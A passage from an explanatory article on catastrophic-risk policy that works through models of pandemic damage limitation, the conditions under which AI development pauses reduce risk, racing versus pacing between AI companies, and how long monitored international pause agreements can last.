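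Measures that limit damage, such as better ventilation, protective masks and stores of food, carry less of this danger. They also work regardless of who released a pathogen or whether anybody broke a rule. Imperfect measures can be effective together because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, a standard model predicts that about 94 percent of people would catch the disease. Measures that halve transmission would reduce this to 58 percent. If other measures cut the remaining transmission by 40 percent, each person would infect 0.9 others on average and the outbreak would die out.

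The model assumes that people mix evenly and keep the measures in place. An organism that also spread through soil and animals, as mirror bacteria might, would not die out just because people stopped infecting one another. Damage limitation is therefore much better used alongside a ban on mirror life than in place of one.

### When delay lowers the risk

Slowing down is a milder form of relinquishment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry leaders soon supported the idea.

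Delay lowers the total danger only if people use the extra time to make the systems safer. Gan divides the danger into "state hazard", which comes from having a system in use and builds up month by month, and "step hazard", which comes from advancing to a more powerful system. If developers take the same steps more slowly, they face the same step hazard plus more months of state hazard.

A simplified version of this reasoning shows when a pause helps. Let h be the monthly danger from present systems and H the total danger still to come from stronger ones, both measured before any further safety research. Suppose safety research reduces both at a monthly rate σ. After a pause of m months, the total danger is

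H × exp(−σm) + (h/σ) × (1 − exp(−σm))

The total danger is the future danger that remains plus the danger people face during the pause. The pause lowers this total if the future danger it removes, σ × H, is greater than the danger during the pause, h.

For example, let H be 1, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe without a pause, and let h be 0.02. At Gan's illustrative rate of 0.086 for safety research, a twelve-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. If the rate is only 0.01, the same pause raises it to about 67 percent.

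Nobody has measured how fast safety research progresses. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but describes one reason that progress may be slow during a pause. Researchers may need more capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, before they can learn how to control such models. If so, stopping development would slow safety research too. The pause would still help with problems that researchers can already study in existing systems.

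The uncertainty makes it hard to promise both safety and a short delay. In Gan's scenario, developers have to cut the final model's danger to about one fifty-seventh of its unprotected level to stay under a monthly limit. If they devoted all their computing power to safety research, this would take about 17 months at the assumed rate of progress and about 34 months at half that rate. The scenario allows only 30 months for all of development, so at the slower rate a regulator who had promised to meet both the limit and the deadline would have to break one promise.

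A mild slowdown may also delay development less than people expect. In the racing model, Gan calculates that cutting the share of computing power devoted to building stronger AI from 50 to 25 percent lengthens an 18-month period of development only to about 22 months, because the total supply of computing power keeps growing.

The growing supply of computing power can help a developer that does its safety work first. In one plan, a laboratory spends the early months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path. After a year's delay, following that path takes only an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. Gan estimates that one version of the plan would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and that customers would lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.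 These figures come from a hypothetical scenario, but they illustrate why what a developer does during a delay can matter as much as the delay's length.

### When rivals can hold back

The usual argument against restraint treats rivals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better for each side whatever the other does, even though both would prefer neither racing to both racing. They object that racing could bring catastrophe on the winner too, and that a country can influence whether its rival races. They accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible.

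Fudenberg and Koh model how one competitor's restraint can affect another's. Two companies choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger unless either company gets ahead of safety research, in which case both face a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

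Fudenberg and Koh compare perpetual racing with "pacing", in which a company that is ahead may wait for its rival and for safety research, after which both advance no faster than safety allows. If the danger from getting ahead is a constant yearly rate λ, there are three possible outcomes:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each expects of the other.
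- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but perpetual racing cannot.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the companies would get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, racing is worthwhile. Above the upper limit, slowing down is worthwhile even against a determined racer. This limit is higher because the company that slows down also loses ground to the racer.

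The next table applies these results to invented figures, with g at 0.5, α at 0.4, β at 0.2, and future profits discounted at 30 percent a year. The last column allows for secrecy and shows how long a company's progress can stay hidden before the temptation to cheat makes pacing impossible.

| Yearly danger from getting ahead of safety | What can last if progress is visible | Longest concealment that still allows pacing |
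|---:|---|---|
| 5% | Racing | Pacing is impossible |
| 12% | Racing or pacing | About 13 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | About 3 years |
| 25% | Pacing | No limit |

At a danger of 5 percent a year, the companies race and have a 63 percent chance of disaster within twenty years. At 25 percent, they can pace each other and avoid disaster. So a moderate danger can be worse than an extreme one, because it does not frighten the companies into stopping. Underestimating the danger can have the same effect. If the true danger is 15 percent a year but both companies believe it is 5 percent, they will race and have a 95 percent chance of disaster within twenty years.

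This is more hopeful than Tan's model, in which each side expects the other to go ahead regardless. But it assumes that everyone knows where the safe limit is and that staying within it removes all danger. Secrecy also weakens the result, because if there is any delay before a company's progress becomes visible, either a race or pacing can last even at the highest levels of danger.

The model also supports building defences early. If the speed of safety research rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits would fall from 10 and 20 percent to 4 and 8 percent, and pacing would become possible at a danger of 5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest placing external evaluators inside companies, so that rivals learn about new capabilities before release and have less reason to fear a hidden lead.

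Gan finds that complete openness could slow a race without any agreement. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This is an idealised case, because real laboratories publish late and keep some findings secret. Openness would also be dangerous when a finding, such as the recipe for a pathogen, could let a single malicious person cause a catastrophe.

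### How long a pause between countries can last

A country that pauses alone may give its rival time to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes twelve months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause safely for about a year.

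In this model, some domestic limits backfire, as More would have predicted, but others reduce the risk. When both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone caps monthly risk, its own systems become safer, but the global chance rises to 97 percent because the cap slows the leader late in development and lets a less careful follower catch up at a dangerous stage. Another unilateral rule, which limits capability research and requires a quarter of computing power to go to safety, lowers the chance to 41 percent.

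A joint pause needs monitoring good enough to deter cheating. In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2, and an open race at 1. If the other country detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets only 1. With a detection probability of p, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, which equals 2.5 when p is about 32 percent. Above that level, cheating is worth less than cooperating, so monitoring can deter a rational government even if it would miss most violations. But monitoring with a detection rate near 32 percent would not reliably protect other countries from a government that cheated anyway, because the cheating would succeed about two times in three.

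Monitoring becomes harder as the pause continues. Both countries keep adding computers, so a secret programme that would need twelve months to catch up with the frozen frontier at the start of the pause would need less than six after two years. Inspectors have to find it sooner, which costs more. After about 19 months in the example, the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the pause can last about 25 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years.

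These dates are illustrations and depend on values Gan chose. When he replaced the example's risks with the much higher ones from his main scenario, an agreement could hold only between about the sixth and tenth months of a pause. Before the sixth month or so, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond to cheating would not be believable.

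The benefit of a joint pause also depends on what happens after it. Gan calculates that a two-year pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the danger ended everywhere once one country safely reached the most advanced level of AI. If the other country kept developing its own, less protected systems, the chance would be 79 percent, almost the same as if both had raced from the start.
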